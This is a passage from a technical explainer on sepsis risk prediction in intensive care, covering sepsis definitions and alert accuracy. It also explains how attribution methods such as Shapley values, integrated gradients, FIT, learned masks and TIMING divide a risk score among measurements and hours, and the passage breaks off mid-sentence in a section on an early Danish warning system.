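# Explaining time-series predictions in intensive care, and whether it improves safety

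## What do these models predict, and what counts as explaining a prediction?

Many hospitals run software that repeatedly estimates, during a patient's stay, how likely that patient is to get dangerously worse. It uses a time series of the vital signs, laboratory results, drugs and orders that accumulate hour by hour in the electronic health record. When the estimate passes a chosen level, the software alerts staff. It often predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The Early Detection of Sepsis Model from Epic, an American health records company, is perhaps the most widely used machine learning model in health care. According to Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Epic counted 125 health care organisations on the first version and 78 on the second in May 2025.

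The models output a numerical score without a reason for it. Explanation methods try to supply the reason, typically by showing which measurements, at which hours, raised the score. Clinicians, developers and regulators have all hoped that these explanations would make the alerts safer to use. Most public research data comes from intensive care units (ICUs), while much of the evidence on deployed models comes from emergency departments and ordinary wards, so it matters where each result was obtained.

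### Sepsis has no agreed starting time

In *The Third International Consensus Definitions for Sepsis and Septic Shock (Sepsis-3)*, an international task force (Singer, Deutschman and colleagues, 2016) defined sepsis as life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by a faulty response to infection, and acknowledged that no gold-standard test for it exists. Anyone who builds a model to predict sepsis therefore has to decide which patients had it, using signs in their records that somebody suspected infection and that organs were failing.

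Three definitions of sepsis are in common use. Sepsis-3 measures organ failure with the SOFA score, which gives 0 to 4 points to each of six organ systems, and requires a rise of at least two points. A fall in platelet count from 160 to 90 thousand per microlitre is enough by itself. SEP-1, the quality measure that US Medicare applies to hospitals, uses an older checklist called SIRS, which covers abnormal temperature, heart rate, breathing rate and white cell count. Singer and colleagues dropped SIRS from Sepsis-3 because many hospital patients without infection meet it, while one in eight critical care patients in Australia and New Zealand with infection and new organ failure did not. Medicare still uses it, and Quality Reporting Center's *SEP-1 Webinar* (2026) covered the changes in version 5.18a. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) designed the third definition, the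 Adult Sepsis Event, for counting cases across hospitals. *Prevalence of Antibiotic-Resistant Pathogens in Culture-Proven Sepsis* gives its infection criterion as a blood culture order and at least four consecutive days of new antibiotics. Clinicians can't apply that criterion on day one, but it suits surveillance, and CDC now bases a hospital mortality measure on the definition, described in *Adult Community-Onset (CO) Sepsis Standardized Mortality Ratio (SMR)*.

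Dutta and colleagues applied computable versions of all three to the same 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital system, in 2024. About two-thirds were emergency visits that ended without admission.

| | Sepsis-3 | SEP-1 | Adult Sepsis Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main use | Research and model building | Medicare quality reporting | Surveillance |
| Evidence of infection | Culture and antibiotics close together | Suspected or confirmed infection in the notes | Blood culture order and four days of new antibiotics |
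| Evidence of organ failure | SOFA up by two or more | Two SIRS signs plus one failing organ | For example, new ventilation, drugs to support blood pressure, or raised lactate |
| Share of encounters | 2.9% | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| Median time from arrival to "time zero" | 4.1 hours | 5.8 hours | 1.7 hours |

The Sepsis-3 definition does not specify when sepsis begins. Cohen, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance*, found three onset times in the literature: organ dysfunction, suspected infection, or whichever comes first. Suppose a nurse draws blood cultures at 08:00, antibiotics follow at 09:00, and the SOFA score rises by two at 14:00. An alert at 10:00 is four hours before onset if onset means organ dysfunction, but two hours after it under the other two definitions. The lead time, the gap between an alert and onset,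 can therefore change sign without any change in the model. Measured accuracy also changes with the definition.

Researchers also use the same name for outcomes they define differently. *Improved Interpretability Without Performance Reduction in a Sepsis Prediction Risk Score* (2025) followed Sepsis-3 for suspected infection but identified organ failure from discharge diagnosis codes. SOFA itself changed in October 2025. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of the updated SOFA-2 score on sepsis diagnosis and prognosis*, applied the old and new scores to 74,615 ICU patients with suspected infection. Of the patients flagged by both scores, only 61% were flagged in the same hour.

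Human reviewers also often disagree about when sepsis began (time zero). In *Variability in Determining Sepsis Time Zero and Bundle Compliance Rates*, Rhee, Brown and colleagues (2018) gave 80 SEP-1 cases to three reviewers at each of three US hospitals. All three agreed on time zero in 29 cases (36%), and their times were within three hours of each other in 67.5%. When sepsis began after admission, exact agreement fell to 16%.

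Clinicians order cultures and antibiotics because they already suspect infection, so a model trained on labels based on these orders learns, in part, to predict what staff will do.

### The input is a table with holes in it

The input for one patient is a table with T rows, one for each time step, and D columns, one for each measurement. Cohen and colleagues used hourly steps and 38 raw variables, such as heart rate, bicarbonate and age, so a two-day stay gives a grid of 48 × 38 = 1,824 cells. Some cells are empty because measurements are taken at different rates. A monitor records heart rate continuously, while a lactate result exists only if somebody ordered the test.

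Developers fill the gaps by imputation. They commonly carry the last value forward, or assume a normal value if there is no earlier one, as Zhu and colleagues did when they computed SOFA. A patient whose bilirubin was never measured is then recorded as having normal liver function. Some algorithms accept missing values directly. Epic's second version does, except that it treats a missing entry for oxygen delivery as room air. How missing values are handled affects explanations as well as predictions, because a method that assigns importance to individual cells can assign it to a value that nobody measured.

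Most published research draws on a few public ICU databases. MIMIC holds records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. MIMIC-III covers 2001 to 2012, and the current version of MIMIC-IV runs to 2022. The eICU database pools about 200,000 stays from 208 US hospitals in 2014 and 2015, but its record-keeping is less uniform. HiRID, from the university hospital in Bern, covers almost 34,000 admissions between 2008 and 2016 at a time resolution of two minutes. Gaps in these records can limit which patients a model learns from. MIMIC-III gives only the date, without the hour, for prescriptions before ICU admission, so Cohen and colleagues had to exclude everyone who was already on antibiotics when they arrived in the unit.

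Some models make only one prediction per ICU stay. *Early prediction of sepsis in the ICU* (2026) compared nine algorithms that use the first 24 hours of a stay to make a prediction about the rest of it. This design is simple, but it cannot update the prediction if a patient worsens on day three, and requiring a 48-hour stay may exclude the patients who deteriorate fastest. Bedside alerts need dynamic prediction, which produces a new estimate at every time step. The score at time t is r(t) = f(x₁, …, xₜ), where x₁ to xₜ are the table rows so far and r(t) estimates the chance that sepsis begins within the next h hours. Cohen and colleagues set h at six and updated hourly. Epic's second version updates every 15 minutes, or 96 times a day for each patient, so anyone explaining a prediction has to specify which of the 96 they mean.

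The function f comes from one of a few families:

- Logistic regression multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds the results to get a total z, and converts z to a probability by 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Epic's first version is a regression of this type, with a penalty that keeps the weights small.
- Boosted trees add up many small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the trees before it. Epic's second version works this way, and each hospital system trains it on its own patients.
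- Recurrent networks process the rows in order and carry a summary of the past from one row to the next. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, is the usual kind.
- Transformers compare time steps with one another directly and learn how much weight each comparison deserves. Some newer sepsis models use them to extract information from doctors' and nurses' notes.

In the MIMIC-III comparison by Cohen and colleagues, boosted trees were more accurate than the more elaborate LSTM under all three interpretations of onset.

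### Good ranking, mostly wrong alerts

Papers usually report the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores above a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Researchers can compute it from one score per hospital stay, usually the patient's highest (encounter-level evaluation), or from every prediction made during the stay (prediction-level evaluation). For the second version of Epic's sepsis model, using the Sepsis-3 definition, Dutta and colleagues got 0.89 at the encounter level and 0.84 at the prediction level, with an eight-hour horizon. The AUROC also depends on which patients are ranked. The prediction-level figure was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on wards and 0.76 in intensive care, where nearly everyone is very ill and patients with sepsis are harder to distinguish from those without it.

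A model can rank patients well and still give misleading probabilities. A model is calibrated if its predicted risks match how often the outcome occurs, so that about 20 in 100 patients given a 20% risk of sepsis go on to develop it. An Epic score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence for Early Sepsis Prediction Using Dynamic Clinical Data* (Singla, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reviewed eight studies of real-time sepsis models and found that few reported calibration properly, although anyone who sets an alert level relies on calibration.

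That level is the alert threshold. Lowering it raises sensitivity, the share of sepsis patients who trigger an alert, and lowers specificity, the share of other patients who do not. Nurses experience the positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct, which depends heavily on how rare the condition is.

Take 1,000 patients of whom 3%, or 30, have sepsis, and a model with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. It catches 24 of the 30. It also raises an alert for 10% of the other 970, which is 97 people. That makes 121 alerts, of which 24 are correct:

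24 / (24 + 97) ≈ 20%

For half the alerts to be correct at the same sensitivity, the model could raise only 24 false alarms among the 970, a specificity of 97.5%. In a unit where 10% of patients have sepsis, 47% of the original model's alerts would be correct, provided it still ranked patients as well there. In the Mass General Brigham data, at a threshold chosen to balance missed cases and false alarms, the Epic model caught 82% of Sepsis-3 cases and flagged 19% of everyone else, and 11% of its alerts were correct.

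### Three things that go by the name of explanation

In work on sepsis alerts, an explanation usually means an account of one prediction for one patient. It is typically an attribution, a number for how much each input raised or lowered the score. For example, a display might show +0.12 for lactate and −0.03 for temperature. A temporal attribution gives a number for every cell of the table, so the lactate at 04:00 and the lactate at 10:00 have separate numbers. Software computes these numbers after the model has produced its score, and they are approximations that may not match what the model used.

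Abgrall, Holder and colleagues (2024), in *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?*, reserve the word "interpretable" for models such as linear regression and small decision trees, where a person can trace how inputs become an output. These models don't need a second method to approximate how they work. The paper's researchers also argue that on structured medical data the loss of accuracy from choosing such a model is often minimal. But even a regression can be hard to understand when it has many inputs. Cohen and colleagues gave their models 75 derived variables in addition to the 38 raw ones. A regression on all of them would have 113 weights, many on overlapping quantities, which a person could inspect but not easily understand.

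A model card describes a model's purpose, training data, tested performance and known limits. The "model facts" sheet that Abgrall and colleagues recommend for ICU clinicians is one example. Regulators rely on such documents, and a hospital can learn from one that nobody has tested the model on patients like its own. But a model card doesn't explain why the patient in bed 7 triggered an alert at 03:15.

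None of these describes what is causing the patient's illness. An attribution is a statement about f. If it gives lactate a large positive number, the recorded lactate raised the score, but finding out whether lowering the patient's lactate would lower their risk takes a trial or a causal model. Abgrall and colleagues describe a model trained on MIMIC-III in which a priest's visit strongly predicted death in hospital. An attribution that gave the visit a large positive number would be accurate, but cancelling the visit would not make the patient less likely to die. Misreading attributions is more dangerous with treatments. A drug that supports blood pressure can raise a risk score because doctors give it to patients in trouble, and a reader who took the attribution as causal might conclude that the drug was doing harm. This mistake is easy to make. Even Abgrall and colleagues say explained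 warnings help practitioners concentrate on "modifiable factors", although an attribution cannot show that modifying a factor would help.

### How an explanation could make care safer

Most alerts are wrong, and an explanation could help clinicians identify the wrong ones. If a clinician sees that the score is high because of a fast pulse, and knows that the patient is in pain after surgery, they could dismiss the alert and spare the patient unnecessary antibiotics. This works only if the reasons shown for false alarms differ from those shown for true ones, but a fast pulse with a high white cell count can trigger either.

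When an alert is right, an explanation may save time. Dutta and colleagues cite evidence that each hour of delay in treating sepsis is associated with 4% higher mortality. If the alert shows that creatinine has been climbing since midnight, a doctor may order cultures without first searching the chart for what triggered it. But the explanation helps only if it contains something the doctor had not already noticed and arrives early enough to use. The median lead time at Mass General Brigham was 3.4 hours under Sepsis-3.

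Abgrall and colleagues observe that developers examine a model's workings to debug it, while clinicians care whether its output makes clinical sense. A developer who finds a priest's visit among the top predictors has found a shortcut, a signal that predicts the label in the data without reflecting the illness. Removing the shortcut before deployment protects later patients without adding to doctors' work. For debugging, an explanation must be faithful, meaning that it matches what the model used. An explanation that is merely plausible, meaning that it matches what a clinician expects to see, would hide the fault.

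After deployment, a monitoring team could pool explanations from thousands of patients to watch for dataset shift, a difference between the data used to build the model and the data it now receives. New laboratory equipment or a change in ordering habits can cause it. If lactate's share of the average score rose from a tenth in March to a third in June, something in the hospital probably changed, but the team would still have to find out whether the alerts had become less accurate.

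## How do attribution methods divide a risk score among measurements and hours?

Most attribution methods change some cells in a patient's table, recalculate the model's risk score, and use the change in score to assign a number to each cell. The methods differ in which cells they change together, how they divide the change in score among the cells, and what values they substitute for the real ones. The choice of substitute values can completely change an explanation.

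### One score, two explanations

Take a model with two inputs and this formula:

score = 0.5 × (lactate now − lactate six hours ago)

Lactate builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen. If a patient's lactate has risen from 1.8 to 3.4 mmol/L, the score is 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8. To divide the 0.8 between the two measurements, a method needs a reference input, a "nothing happening" patient to compare this one with. (Papers often call it the baseline.) In a linear model like this one, the attribution of input i is

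φᵢ = wᵢ × (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)

where wᵢ is the input's weight, xᵢ the patient's value and x′ᵢ the reference value. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, give this result for Shapley values, with the average patient as the reference. Integrated gradients and one-at-a-time replacement, both described below, reduce to the same formula when the model is linear. The methods therefore agree here, and only the reference input can change the answer.

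| Reference input | Lactate now | Lactate six hours ago | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 at both times | 0.5 × 3.4 = +1.7 | −0.5 × 1.8 = −0.9 | 0.8 |
| 1.8 at both times | 0.5 × 1.6 = +0.8 | −0.5 × 0 = 0 | 0.8 |

Both rows are correct. The zero reference compares the patient with somebody who had no lactate, which is biologically impossible. The reference of 1.8 compares the patient with the same patient if nothing had changed in six hours. A doctor who saw "lactate six hours ago: −0.9" might think the earlier reading was reassuring, but it lowered the score only compared with an even lower reading, which would have made the rise steeper.

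*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) advises developers to choose a reference input with a score near zero, such as a black picture for an image model. Both references in the table score exactly zero, so this advice doesn't determine which one to use. Patient records also have no equivalent of a black picture, since a blood pressure of zero would mean the patient was dead. Developers usually rescale each measurement so that zero stands for its average. A reference of all zeros then represents the average patient in the training data, who in an ICU database is seriously ill.

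### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout among players who earned it together. In an attribution, the inputs are the players and the payout is the difference between the patient's score and the reference score.

Suppose a fast pulse alone would raise a score by 0.1, a high lactate alone would raise it by 0.2, and the two together raise it by 0.5. If we add the pulse first, it contributes 0.1 and lactate contributes the remaining 0.4. If we add lactate first, it contributes 0.2 and the pulse 0.3. Averaging the two orders gives 0.2 for the pulse and 0.3 for lactate. With M inputs the general formula is

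φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every subset S of the other inputs. v(S) is the model's score when only the inputs in S keep their real values. The factorials give how often each subset occurs across all possible orders of the inputs.

Lundberg and Lee, whose version is called SHAP, studied explanations that give each input one number and add the numbers up. They proved that, among these explanations, only Shapley values have all three of the following properties. The attributions and the reference score add up to the prediction. An input that the method treats as missing gets zero. If the model changes so that an input contributes more, that input's attribution doesn't fall.

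Shapley values are hard to compute exactly because M inputs have 2ᴹ subsets. For the 1,824 cells of a two-day stay, the number of subsets has 550 digits. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP instead runs the model on a sample of subsets and fits a weighted linear regression to the scores. The regression's coefficients estimate the Shapley values, and subsets that are nearly empty or nearly full get the most weight.

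An attribution method also needs a way to replace the value of an input that is "switched off". *DynSHAP* (2026) contrasts two approaches. Marginal replacement ignores the correlations between inputs, so a patient in shock may be assigned a healthy patient's lactate value. Conditional replacement draws values that fit the rest of the record, and it produced more realistic patient histories. However, it can give credit to inputs the model doesn't use. If a model uses only lactate, blood pressure still gets some of the credit because knowing it changes the lactate value we would expect.

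Boosted trees, which Epic's second sepsis model uses, allow a shortcut for computing exact Shapley values. Each tree has a limited number of branches, so the software can work down them and keep count for all subsets of inputs at once. Computing time grows with the size of the trees instead of doubling with every added input. Developers of tree models have often relied on another measure, called gain, which adds up how much each input reduced the model's error during training. As *Explanation of Machine Learning Models Using Shapley Additive Explanation* (2021) explains in an application to hospital data, an input's gain can fall when the model relies on it more. Gain also describes the whole model, so it can't explain a single alert.

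A tree model usually receives summaries of the time series, such as "change in lactate over six hours", and an attribution can only be as detailed as those summaries. This can be an advantage, because it can remove ambiguity about how to divide the score. If the lactate model above had the change of 1.6 as its only input and the reference were no change, the whole 0.8 would go to that input.

If a developer explains a recurrent network by applying Kernel SHAP only to the latest row of data, while holding the network's summary of the past fixed, the explanation leaves out everything that happened earlier. Bento, Saleiro and colleagues (2020) point out in *TimeSHAP* that an earlier study of ICU mortality did this. They built TimeSHAP to explain the predictions of a recurrent network that detects bank account takeovers. The method scores events by replacing whole rows with average values from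 the training data, features by replacing whole columns, and both together by replacing single cells.

TimeSHAP reduces computation by grouping inputs. It splits the sequence into an older and a newer part, treats each as one player in the Shapley calculation, and finds the longest older part whose contribution stays below a chosen tolerance. It then treats that part as a single input. For cell-level attributions, the method first finds the most important events and features, then scores only the cells where they intersect individually and groups the rest. In an illustration with 60 events and 10 features, it groups the first 53 events and finds two important events and three important features. This reduces 600 cells to 13 groups, which have only 8,192 (2¹³) possible combinations. Grouping old events suits fraud detection, where they rarely matter. In a hospital, however, a two-day rise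 in creatinine could fall within the grouped events, and the explanation would not show which hours contributed to the score.

Later methods adapt the idea to medicine. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Irregular Temporal Classification of Multidrug Resistance Acquisition* (2024) applied IT-SHAP to ICU patients. IT-SHAP explains the prediction at every time step from the steps up to that point. WindowSHAP groups neighbouring hours into windows. *DynSurvX* (Nguyen and Guilloux, 2026) first scores each measurement's whole history as one input, then divides only the important histories into shorter and shorter intervals. This method took 41–80% less time than WindowSHAP. It was tested on simulated data and on patients with liver disease or breast cancer, whose measurements are far sparser than an ICU monitor's.

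### Integrated gradients

A gradient measures how fast the score changes when one input changes slightly. Gradients are quick to compute for a neural network, but a gradient at the patient's own values can mislead. If a model's risk score rises with lactate up to 4 mmol/L and then levels off, the gradient for a patient at 6 mmol/L is zero, even though lactate is the reason for the high score.

Sundararajan and colleagues solved this by adding up gradients along a straight line from the reference input x′ to the patient x:

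IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

Here α is the fraction of the way along the line from the reference (α = 0) to the patient (α = 1), and the inputs in between are blends of the two. For each input, the software averages the gradient at 20 to 300 points along the line and multiplies the average by the input's difference from the reference. The attributions add up to the difference between the patient's score and the reference score, a property called completeness. The method doesn't suit tree-based models, because their output changes in steps and so has a gradient of zero almost everywhere.

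Integrated gradients and Shapley values can disagree even when they share a reference input. Sundararajan and colleagues describe a score equal to the smaller of two inputs, with values 1 and 3 and a reference of zero for both. The first input is the smaller one all along the straight line from the reference to these values, so integrated gradients assigns it the whole score of 1. Shapley values give each input one half, because neither could raise the score alone. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer over the other is "somewhat subjective".

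Proponents of integrated gradients argued that it is the natural choice because of the axioms it satisfies. Other researchers later found counterexamples to the claims of uniqueness, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) supplied four corrected sets of axioms. Such proofs show which method follows from a set of axioms, but not whether a clinician needs those axioms or which reference input to use.

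### Changing one cell at a time

In occlusion, the simplest method to explain, the software replaces one cell or a block of cells, runs the model again and records how much the score changes. The replacement may be zero, a fixed value or random noise. Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues (2020) introduced an "augmented" version in *What went wrong and when?* that draws the replacement from real values of the same measurement in the data, which avoids impossible numbers. Permutation swaps values among patients in a batch, with a similar effect.

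Occlusion, which replaces one measurement at a time, works badly when measurements affect the score in combination. In the earlier example, removing lactate from the full record lowers the score by 0.4, from 0.5 to 0.1, and removing the pulse lowers it by 0.3, to 0.2. Together the drops come to 0.7, which is more than the full score. Occlusion can also assign too little. If either of two abnormal results is enough to trigger an alert, removing one changes nothing, so both are assigned zero. *ISeeU* (2019), an early system for explaining predictions of ICU death over time, used Shapley values partly for this reason.

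Each cell needs its own run of the model, which takes a lot of computation when the data are dense. Yadav and Subbian (2025), in *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications*, studied predictions of circulatory failure in the Swiss HiRID database, with 231 features every five minutes for a week. That is 465,696 cells, too many to replace one at a time. Their model also made a new prediction at each of the 2,016 time steps, so a full set of attributions for one patient, with one map per prediction, would hold about 939 million numbers. Occluding larger blocks reduces the work, but someone has to choose the block length without knowing in advance how many hours a warning sign takes to develop.

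### FIT: what did the new measurement add?

Tonekaboni and colleagues' own method, Feature Importance in Time or FIT, starts from the fact that a risk estimate moves as new data arrives. It asks how much of the latest movement one new measurement would have produced by itself. Its formula is

I(S, t) = KL(p_now ‖ p_before) − KL(p_now ‖ p_S)

The set S holds the measurement of interest. p_now is the prediction from all the data up to time t, p_before is the prediction one step earlier, and p_S is the prediction from the earlier data plus only S's values at time t. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p ln(p/q), measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, summing over the possible outcomes.

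Suppose the predicted risk rises from 10% at 05:00 to 40% at 06:00, when a lactate result and a pulse reading arrive. The first divergence is 0.31. If the lactate alone would have raised the risk to 35%, its second divergence is 0.01 and it scores about 0.31 − 0.01 = 0.30. If the pulse alone would have raised the risk to 12%, its second divergence is 0.25 and it scores 0.06.

To find p_S, the method fills in the measurements it treats as not yet seen. A second neural network, trained on the same patients, learns what the next row of the table is likely to contain given the history. The software draws many possible rows that agree with S, runs the model on each and averages the predictions. The replacements are more realistic than zeros or noise if the second network is good, but the method requires a set of model runs for each measurement at each hour.

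FIT scores differ somewhat from the usual attributions because the divergence measures the size of a change in the prediction, not its direction. A fall in risk from 40% to 10% would therefore give positive scores, just as a rise would. A negative score means that the measurement alone would have moved the prediction further from its final value. FIT also covers only the effect each measurement had when it arrived. It can explain why the risk score jumped at 06:00, but it doesn't measure how much a lactate from midnight still matters at that time.

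### Learned masks

Masking methods now dominate research on explaining time series, according to *Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers* (2026). A mask is a table of the same shape as the patient's record, with a number between 0 and 1 in every cell. Where the mask is 1, the real value stays. Where it is 0, a replacement takes over:

new value = m × real value + (1 − m) × replacement

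The software adjusts the mask to hide as much of the record as possible while keeping the model's prediction nearly the same, and the cells that remain visible are the explanation.

Crabbé and van der Schaar (2021), in *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks*, brought this idea from images to time series and called their method Dynamask. Its replacement is an average of the same measurement over neighbouring hours, or a blur that gives nearer hours more weight. Hiding a sudden fall in blood pressure therefore smooths the fall away and leaves the general level alone. The mask minimises a sum of three terms:

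prediction error + λₐ × (distance from keeping a fraction a of the cells) + λ_c × (jumps in the mask from hour to hour)

The weights λₐ and λ_c set how much the last two terms count. In the paper's experiment on predicting death in the MIMIC-III database, each patient had 31 features over 48 hours, or 1,488 cells, so a mask with a = 0.1 keeps about 149 of them. The software can fit masks for several values of a and choose the smallest mask that reproduces the prediction closely enough. Each patient needs a separate optimisation, which makes masks slow for a system that updates every few minutes.

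The last term in Dynamask penalises jumps over time, so its masks will tend to be smooth whether or not the model relied on the data smoothly. Yadav and Subbian favour masks for critical care partly because their scores change smoothly, as patients' conditions usually do. That smoothness deserves some suspicion, since it may come from the penalty rather than the model.

Averaging over neighbouring hours has another weakness, which Enguehard (2023), in *Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions*, illustrates with a series of regular spikes. A model may ignore a spike that recurs at steady intervals. Flattening one of them makes the series look abnormal, the prediction changes, and the harmless spike appears important. A better replacement would be another ordinary spike. Enguehard's method, ExtremalMask, therefore trains a small neural network, NN, to produce the replacement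 values along with the mask. It minimises

‖m‖₁ + ‖NN(x)‖₁ + prediction error

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values. The middle term pulls the replacements towards zero. Without it the network could copy the patient's record exactly, the mask could hide every cell, and the prediction would stay the same without explaining anything.

*Explaining Time Series via Contrastive and Locally Sparse Perturbations* (2024) points out that learned replacements can also be unrealistic, and trains its own to resemble real series with a different outcome. Medical researchers sometimes prefer plainer replacements. *Multimodal Interpretable Data-Driven Models for Early Prediction of Antimicrobial Multidrug Resistance* (2024), for example, used Dynamask with a simple average of earlier values because it made the results easier to interpret.

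A mask can mark a cell as important, but like a FIT score, it doesn't show whether the measurement raised or lowered the predicted risk.

### Attention weights

Some networks contain numbers that look like an explanation already. An attention layer gives each time step a weight, αₜ = exp(eₜ) / Σ exp(eₛ), where eₜ is a relevance score that the network has learned to compute. The weights are positive and add up to 1. RETAIN, a recurrent network from 2016, has two sets of them. It summarises a patient as

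c = Σ αₜ (βₜ ⊙ vₜ)

where vₜ is the network's encoding of what happened at step t, αₜ weights the step as a whole, and βₜ weights the parts of its encoding, one by one. Combining the two gives a number for each feature at each step at almost no extra cost, but only if the hospital is willing to use this kind of network for its predictions.

Attention weights describe only an intermediate stage of the calculation, and later layers may use the information heavily or hardly at all. Crabbé and van der Schaar cite research on other networks in which attention weights could change substantially without affecting the predictions. Because the weights always add up to 1, their total is the same for a patient at very low risk as for a patient in shock.

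Researchers still use attention in new models. *GARLIC* (2026), which produces attention-based attributions for ICU data, sometimes highlights normal, stable values, mainly in patients it correctly predicts to be safe. One remedy the paper proposes is to penalise high importance for normal values during training. That would make the display look more clinical, but a steady blood pressure is a good reason for a low risk score.

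### TIMING: keeping parts of the patient real

*TIMING* (Jang, Kim and Yang, 2025) revisits integrated gradients and identifies two problems with its straight line from a zero reference to the patient's record. Halfway along the line, every value is half its real size, so in raw units a temperature of 38.8 °C and a pulse of 120 become 19.4 °C and 60. Rescaling the data first makes these blends less unrealistic, but they may still be unlike anything in the training data, and a model's gradients there may mean little.

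The other problem is that all the values shrink in the same proportion. If lactate doubled overnight in the patient's record, it also doubles overnight in every record along the line, and its relation to the pulse stays the same. The method therefore never computes gradients on a record in which one of these patterns is missing while the rest of the patient's data are unchanged.

TIMING keeps randomly chosen segments of the record at their real values while the rest shrinks. A segment is one measurement over a run of consecutive hours. The algorithm works like this:

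1. Scale the whole record to a fraction α of its size.
2. Choose random segments and put the real values back. The default for MIMIC-III is 50 segments, each 10 to 48 hours long.
3. Compute the gradient of the score for every cell, and discard it for the cells just restored.
4. Move to the next value of α, choose new segments and repeat.
5. For each cell, average the gradients that were not discarded and multiply by the cell's real value.

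As a formula, the attribution of measurement d at time t is

TIMING(t, d) = x(t, d) × E[ ∫₀¹ ∂f(z) / ∂x(t, d) dα ]

where z is the partly restored record and the average E covers the random choices in which cell (t, d) was not restored. Restoring isolated cells would also keep the record closer to the patient, but it would leave a jagged series, with a lactate of 3.4 at 04:00, 1.7 at 05:00 and 3.4 again at 06:00. Whole segments preserve real stretches of the patient's course, although the values still jump where a restored stretch meets a shrunken one. Because the algorithm draws new segments at each step of a single pass, it needs no more passes than ordinary integrated gradients, and takes about 0.04 seconds per patient.

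TIMING loses completeness, the property that attributions add up to the score's change from the reference. Suppose a score is the product of two inputs, both equal to 1, with a zero reference. The score rises from 0 to 1, and integrated gradients gives each input one half. If TIMING restores the other input to its actual value half of the time, each input gets 1 on those occasions and one half on the rest, an average of 0.75. The two attributions then add up to 1.5, although the score rose by only 1, so a display can't present them as shares of the score.

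TIMING also requires a choice of reference. In the lactate model, the gradients are the same everywhere, so restoring segments does not change the attributions, which are again +1.7 and −0.9.

| Method | Shows direction? | Adds up to the change in score? | Cost of one explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | Yes | Yes | 2ᴹ subsets if exact; far less for trees or by sampling |
| Integrated gradients | Yes | Yes | 20 to 300 gradient calculations |
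| Occlusion, permutation | Yes, if the sign is kept | No | At least one model run per cell or block |
| FIT | No | No | Many model runs per measurement and hour, plus a second network |
| Learned masks | No | No | A separate optimisation for each patient |
| Attention weights | No | No | Almost none, but only for networks with attention |
| TIMING | Yes | No | About 0.04 seconds on MIMIC-III |

### When nobody took the measurement

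All these methods start from the model's input table after software has filled in the missing values, so they can't distinguish laboratory results from those estimates.

Suppose the patient's only lactate result is the 1.8 from six hours ago, and the software carries it forward. The lactate model then receives 1.8 for both times, and the score is zero. With a zero reference, the attributions are +0.9 for lactate now and −0.9 for lactate six hours ago. A single blood test has produced two large, opposite attributions, one of them for an hour when nobody drew blood.

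Now suppose the current value of 3.4 is real, but nobody measured lactate six hours earlier and the software assumes a normal 1.0. The score becomes 0.5 × (3.4 − 1.0) = 1.2. With a reference of zero, integrated gradients assigns −0.5 to the assumed reading. With a reference of 1.0, it assigns zero, because it multiplies by the distance from the reference, which is zero. The explanation then gives the assumed reading no weight, even though that reading helped produce the score and a real reading of 3.0 would have lowered the score to 0.2.

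Lundberg and Lee's "missingness" rule gives zero attribution to missing inputs, meaning those the explanation method has switched off for its own comparisons. A blank that the hospital's software has already filled counts as present, so the rule does not require its attribution to be zero.

Many developers add a column for each test that records whether anyone performed it. This lets a model distinguish a normal result from an assumed one, but it also gives the model information about what worried the staff. For example, a score could be 0.4 × (lactate measured?) + 0.5 × (lactate − 1.0), where the first term's indicator is 1 if lactate was measured and 0 if not, and a missing result is filled in as 1.0. A patient with a measured lactate of 1.0 scores 0.4, and an unmeasured patient scores 0. The whole difference is attributed to the indicator and none to the value, because the score rose when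 somebody ordered the test. If the display merges the two under the label "lactate", the doctor will read that lactate raised the risk and find a normal result in the chart.

Separating the value from its indicator causes a different problem, because Shapley values and occlusion may then run the model on contradictory inputs, such as a lactate of 3.4 marked as unmeasured. Developers can avoid these contradictions by switching the two columns on and off together, but then they can't tell which one mattered. Models that accept blanks directly, as Epic's second version mostly does, avoid invented values, but a blank can still receive an attribution because each tree sends it down one branch or another.

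Removing a measurement from a time series is awkward for the same reasons. When Tonekaboni and colleagues tested how deleting important values changed a model's accuracy, they replaced each value with the previous measurement, because neighbouring hours carry much of the same information. To judge an attribution, a reader needs to know how often each input was missing and what replaced it. *ISeeU* lists both for every measurement, but a bedside alert has little room for such a table.

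### An early system for clinicians

*Explainable artificial intelligence model to predict acute critical illness* (Lauritsen, Kristensen and colleagues, 2020) describes one of the first warning systems designed to show clinicians attributions over time, the explainable AI early warning score (xAI-EWS). It predicted sepsis, acute kidney injury and acute lung injury, using data from 163,050 admissions of residents of four Danish municipalities between 2012 and 2017. These were admissions to all kinds of hospital departments, including intensive care. Emergency doctors chose the inputs, 27 laboratory values and six vital signs, and kept the list short so that they could discuss the explanations with the engineers. The model read the last 24 hours of data in hourly steps.

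The network was a temporal convolutional network, which looks for patterns in short runs of hours and then combines them over longer ones. For the explanations, Lauritsen and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation. This method starts with the network's output and passes it backwards, layer by layer, dividing it at each neuron among the neurons that fed it:

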